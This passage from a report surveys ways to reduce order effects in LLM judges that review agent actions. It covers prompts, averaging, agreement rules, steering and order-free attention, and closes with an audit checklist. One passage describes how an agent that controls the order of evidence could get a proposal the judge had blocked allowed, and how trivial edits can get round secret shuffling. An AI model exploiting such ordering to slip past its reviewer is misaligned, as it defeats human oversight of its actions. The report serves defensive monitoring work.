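In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found patterns of internal activity linked to biased answers in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, and reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32% by adjusting them. The patterns in the two models were almost unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.01 on a scale where 1 means identical. However, separately trained networks organise their internal activity in arbitrary ways, so the patterns could be unrelated even if the biases work the same way in both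 models.

Researchers could test for copying more directly by training two models of the same design on the same text, except with psychology research and popular accounts of it removed from one model's training text. They could then give both models opposing evidence in both orders. If the models showed recency effects of similar size, knowledge of the experiments could not be the main cause.

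## What reduces order effects and what it costs

If a company's reviewing model approves the folder deletion in one order and blocks it in the other, the company can try rewording the instructions, judging each request in a new conversation, combining verdicts from several orders, or changing how the model processes the file. Rewording takes almost no effort but is the least reliable of the four.

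### Instructions in the prompt

Bessis and colleagues repeated their criminal cases with three alternative sets of instructions. Under the standard instructions, the recency effect was about 1.5 points on the guilt scale for GPT-4o and about 0.4 for GPT-5.2. The table shows how much each alternative changed the effect.

| Instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act as an impartial legal expert | −0.19 | +0.03 |
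| Take time and reason carefully | −0.32 | +0.07 |
| Reason carefully and be ready to justify the rating | −0.16 | +0.39 |

Only two of the changes were statistically significant. Asking GPT-4o for careful thought reduced its order effect by 0.32 points (p = 0.003), or about a fifth, while asking GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased the effect by 0.39 points (p < 0.001), nearly doubling it. Chance could explain the differences between the three prompts' results for GPT-4o, so careful thought may not be the best of the three. A company that kept a helpful prompt when it changed models could therefore end up with a larger order effect. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 reduced the effect by about 1.1 points, more than three times as much as the best prompt did.

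Both models could answer only with a number, so they wrote no reasoning or justification. Bessis and colleagues left out step-by-step reasoning because it would have overlapped with the intermediate rating they were studying. Written reasoning reduced option-order effects in Li and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, but in Igoe and colleagues' biology experiment it shifted weight towards later evidence, which would make a recency effect worse.

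Debiasing prompts seem to reduce some option-order biases more than others. In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues tested such prompts on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Without the prompts, the models chose the first option on opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time. The prompts improved a score for independence from position on these questions by 40.5%. They made almost no difference on pairwise comparisons, where order decided 30% to 66% of the choices without them. On tests of judgment biases such as anchoring, the prompts lowered accuracy by 4.4%.

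The large gain is hard to interpret. A model scores perfectly when it picks the first option half the time, but random picking would select that option only 36.8% of the time, so a model could score perfectly and still favour the first option. Huang and colleagues also calculated the gain by comparing a neutral prompt with a biased one, so the gain over an ordinary prompt could be smaller.

Bini and colleagues told their 12 older models to think like a rational investor, which made the answers modestly more rational. Adding further useful information to that instruction didn't help. None of their questions tested order effects.

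To reduce anchoring, Kraishan added a sentence asking the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios and in five of the seven models, but the average score fell only from about 0.163 to 0.148. On a scale from 0 to 100, an anchor that had moved the answer by 16 points would still move it by almost 15. With only five scenarios, even this small reduction could be due to chance (p = 0.057). When a company knows that a number, such as a ticket's place in the queue, is irrelevant, deleting it from the file is more reliable.

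### A new conversation for each request

Judging each request in a new conversation prevents earlier verdicts from affecting the next one, as long as a search tool doesn't retrieve them. Temkit recommends this wherever a wrong verdict has serious consequences. It costs more because the provider can't reuse earlier processing from a shared conversation.

If a company can't afford to do this for every request, Temkit suggests doing it only for requests the model is uncertain about, since earlier verdicts affected these about twice as much. The model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" show how uncertain it is. But if the company reads those probabilities in the shared conversation, the history may have shifted them, so it should set a generous cutoff for what counts as uncertain.

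The cheaper alternative is to mix requests that the model will probably approve with ones it will probably block. This prevented drift in Temkit's test, but the models' answers still differed by an average of 0.46 standard deviations from the ones they gave when they judged each item alone. The shift was apparently towards "yes" again, although Temkit interprets the score as a shift towards "no". The company would also have to guess the verdicts in advance to mix the batch properly. Shuffling avoids the guesswork but balances the batch only roughly.

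Temkit also advises tracking the ratio of approvals to rejections. This takes little effort and could reveal a batch in which the model's decisions have drifted. It would miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out, and a real run of dangerous requests would set off a false alarm.

None of these measures affects the order of the two notes within a single request.

### Averaging over several orders

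With two notes, the company can run the model on both orders and average the danger scores. If the model gives the deletion 80 out of 100 when the warning comes last and 45 when it comes first, the average is 62.5, which the company can compare with its threshold for blocking.

With ten notes, running every order is impractical, so the company would have to use a random sample of orders. Suppose the model rates danger from 1 to 10, and its ratings of one file have a standard deviation of 0.3 across random orders. If the company draws nine orders independently and averages the ratings, the typical error due to order is

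> 0.3 / √9 = 0.1

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so reducing it to 0.05 would take 36 runs. The error is measured against the model's average over all possible orders, which may itself be wrong. If the correct rating is 7 and the model's average over all orders is 5, averaging nine runs will give a result close to 5. Averaging removes the dependence on one order because some orders raise the rating and others lower it, but it can't remove an error that is the same in every order.

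*Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise warns that averaging over orders doesn't correct a model judge's preferences, and that less disagreement between orders doesn't establish accuracy or fairness. In Igoe and colleagues' biology experiment, for example, Qwen3 still misjudged opposing findings even with averaging over both orders.

The result also depends on which orders are run. A common shortcut is rotation, which moves the first item to the end on each run until every item has been in every position. For three notes, the orders are ABC, BCA and CAB, so A comes before B in two of the three. If B seems stronger after A, as it would under a contrast effect, rotation leaves part of that effect in the average. Running each order in reverse as well would balance every pair but double the number of runs. *Rotation Is Not Enough* proposes sets of orders that reduce the variation with no more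 runs than rotation needs.

The company may need to vary the order of more than the evidence. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a judge's scores also depend on the order of the possible scores and the grading criteria in the prompt. The paper's remedy is again to average over different orders. The number of runs grows quickly if the company tries every combination, since two orders each of the evidence, the criteria and the answers make eight runs. Randomly ordering all three lists on each run takes fewer runs.

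### Requiring the orders to agree

A company can require the model to reach the same verdict in several orders before acting on it, instead of averaging. Suppose the model blocks a certain action in 80% of orders and allows it in 20%. A single run in a random order allows the action 20% of the time, and a majority vote of three such runs allows it 10.4% of the time. If all three runs must agree, the action is allowed 0.8% of the time, blocked 51.2% of the time, and left undecided 48% of the time.

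Bounite and Iklassov tested this rule on the recorded decisions of their seven judges. For each proposed action, they drew two separate sets of random orders and counted how often the two sets led to contradictory decisions.

| Judge | One order: contradictory | Majority of three: contradictory / undecided | All three agree: contradictory / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3% | 2% / 0% | 0% / 5% |
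| Qwen3.8-27B | 7% | 5% / 0% | 0% / 10% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8% | 4% / 1% | 0% / 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26% | 17% / 1% | 1% / 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 28% / 10% | 1% / 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 28% / 1% | 1% / 57% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 39% | 28% / 1% | 2% / 57% |

Requiring agreement across orders reduced contradictory decisions from 3–47% to 0–2%, but it tripled the number of runs and left 5% to 65% of the actions undecided. A person could probably handle the undecided cases from the three steadiest judges. With the other judges, the rule is mostly useful for showing that they are unsuitable. Requiring agreement across five orders left these weaker judges undecided on even more actions, 51% to 80%.

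These figures again measure only consistency, so a judge that wrongly allows an action in every order will pass the test. The benefit also depends on what happens to undecided actions. Blocking them is safe only where a needless block does little harm. If they go to a person who approves almost everything, as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did, many of them could be approved.

The rule also helps when the party requesting the action assembles the file. Of the proposals they didn't allow in the standard order, every judge except Gemini allowed 71% to 86% in at least one random order, so an agent that could choose the order might find one that gets its proposal allowed. Bounite and Iklassov therefore have the reviewing software shuffle the evidence with a secret key. The same request always gets the same three orders, so the agent can't resubmit it until a favourable set comes up.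 In a live test with Llama-3.1-8B, changing the order in which the evidence arrived changed 41 of 98 decisions when the judge saw the evidence in that order and none when the software shuffled it first. The method doesn't stop an agent from getting new orders by making trivial edits to the evidence.

Using a single fixed order, such as alphabetical, also prevents the requester from choosing the order, at a third of the cost. But it doesn't show which decisions depend on that order. Gemini's decision in the standard order differed from its majority decision across random orders on 2% of proposals, while Mistral-Nemo's differed on 48%.

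A similar rule for comparing two answers is to record a tie when the judge's choice changes after the answers are swapped. This would produce many ties with small or older judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3 4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B. When Zarei and colleagues had their four judges choose between summaries with no ties allowed, 24% to 53% of verdicts changed with the order.

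Declaring a tie when the two orders disagree can lower accuracy where one answer is clearly better. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 85 pairs out of 100, wrong in both on 5, and changes its verdict with the order on 10. Using a single order gets 90 pairs right on average, but the tie rule gets only 85, because it discards the correct half of the inconsistent verdicts. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026), a different paper from Shi and colleagues' *Judging the Judges*, found losses of 3 to 13 points on deliberately tricky pairs with a clear answer. On other material, the rule improved Gemini Flash's results by 4.7 points and made no significant difference to three other judges.

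That paper also found that a prompt combining step-by-step reasoning with a scoring guide made verdicts more consistent between the two orders, so the judge declared fewer ties. The remedies can therefore complement each other, since a better prompt can reduce ties even if it doesn't remove the order effect.

### Changing the model's internal computation

In addition to testing prompts, Huang and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of Llama and Qwen while the models answered. They compared the models' activity under instructions that encouraged a bias with their activity under instructions that discouraged it, and took the average difference as a direction, v. They then subtracted a multiple of it from the activity h at one layer:

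> h′ = h − α × v

Larger values of α make the adjustment stronger. At the best settings, the share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32%, from 50% to roughly 35% on the study's scale.

The adjustments lowered Llama's scores on 25 tests of other abilities by an average of less than one point. Qwen's scores on those tests fell by 19 points with the adjustment for judgment biases, and by 10.8 points with the adjustment for information-processing biases, which include order effects in pairwise comparisons. Weaker adjustments were enough for Qwen's social biases and its tendency to choose the first option in opinion questions, and these lowered its scores by about one point or less.

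Subtracting a random direction also reduced bias, and the directions that Huang and colleagues calculated did only 1.6% better. A direction calculated for one family of biases worked about as well on the others. Most of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing the model's usual answers rather than from removing a particular bias. Huang and colleagues also searched 93 combinations of layer and strength for each model and family, using 100 samples per family. If they used the same samples to choose the settings and measure the result, luck would make the best settings look better than they are. Losing 19 points of general ability is a poor trade for a somewhat less biased reviewer. The experiment also didn't test opposing evidence in two orders.

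A more direct approach is to change how the model processes certain items so that their order can't matter. Attention sums contributions from many tokens, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Order matters only because of causal masking and position encoding. A designer can neutralise both by blocking each note from attending to the other and giving both the same starting position. The question at the end still attends to both notes, so the model can compare them there, and swapping them leaves the verdict unchanged apart from rounding.

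*One Pass, Any Order* (2026) applies this idea to recommending films and books. With Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, the rankings were almost identical whatever the order of the candidates, and their quality remained competitive. The method needs only one run, so it uses much less compute at inference than averaging. *Set-LLM* (2025) describes another design that removes order bias without losing accuracy or speed.

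These designs require access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model from a provider can't use them unless the provider offers them. Separating the notes also makes it harder to interpret a note that refers to the other. If the reassurance reads "the backup covers that folder too", the model can't use the warning to identify the folder while processing the reassurance. It has to make the connection later, when it reaches the question.

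A further problem is that existing models were never trained on inputs in which several items share a position. In *RoToR*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) identify this mismatch as one reason earlier methods that require no retraining have had limited success. Their method changes the position numbers as little as possible.

### When the order carries information

A model that ignores order will make mistakes when the order matters. If a file contains the entries "access granted" and "access revoked" without timestamps, the model must give the same verdict whichever happened last, so it will be wrong about one of the two histories. Averaging the model's scores over both orders has the same flaw, and the average would not fit either history.

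Bounite and Iklassov shuffle only the parts of a file whose order has no meaning, and keep conversation turns in order. Yoon and colleagues add a step called selective routing, which lets their system handle inputs whether or not their order matters. The routing needs its own test, because sending a timeline to the order-free method could turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

Writing the time into each entry preserves the sequence, but Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest that models make limited use of dates alone. It may be safer for the company's software to work out the current state first and give the model one item, such as "access revoked on Tuesday, replacing Monday's grant". Each correction should also move with the report it corrects.

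### An audit for a deployed judge

A company can check its own reviewing model as follows.

1. **Collect cases.** Use several hundred real requests, including difficult ones, and have experts decide the correct verdicts. Add versions in which one changed fact or rule should reverse the verdict, to catch a judge that is consistent because it ignores the evidence.

2. **Mark what can move.** Separate independent facts from timelines, corrections and conversations. Remove linking words such as "however" from the independent facts.

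3. **Measure the rerun baseline.** Run identical files at least twice with the model, settings and instructions that the company actually uses. If many verdicts change, run each order repeatedly and compare how often the model blocks.

4. **Change one thing at a time.** Reverse the evidence, then separately the possible answers, the grading criteria, the date labels, and the position of the policy and the question. For long files, also move a decisive fact through the beginning, middle and end. If the model judges requests in batches, compare its verdicts with those it gives in new conversations.

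5. **Count the changes by type.** Record switches between "approve" and "block" separately from switches to or from "ask", and note which item each new verdict follows. Report how many cases received a decision as well, because a judge that always answers "ask" is perfectly consistent. Zarei and colleagues use separate measures for these two properties.

6. **Count the errors in each order.** Weight wrong approvals and wrong blocks by the harm they cause. If an outsider or an agent can choose the order, use the worst order found, and treat it as a lower limit on what a determined search could achieve.

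7. **Test the remedy on new cases.** Measure errors, undecided cases, cost and delay, including on timelines where order should matter. Use some orders that the remedy itself doesn't use, since *Rotation Is Not Enough* shows that an audit can share the blind spots of the orders it relies on.

8. **Repeat the audit after any change to the model or the prompt.** Check the direction of each bias as well as its size.

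The fewer cases the audit includes, the higher the flip rate it could miss. If none of 100 verdicts changes, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about 1% with 300 cases. At 10,000 requests a day, a 1% rate would mean 100 decisions a day that depend on the order of material in the file.
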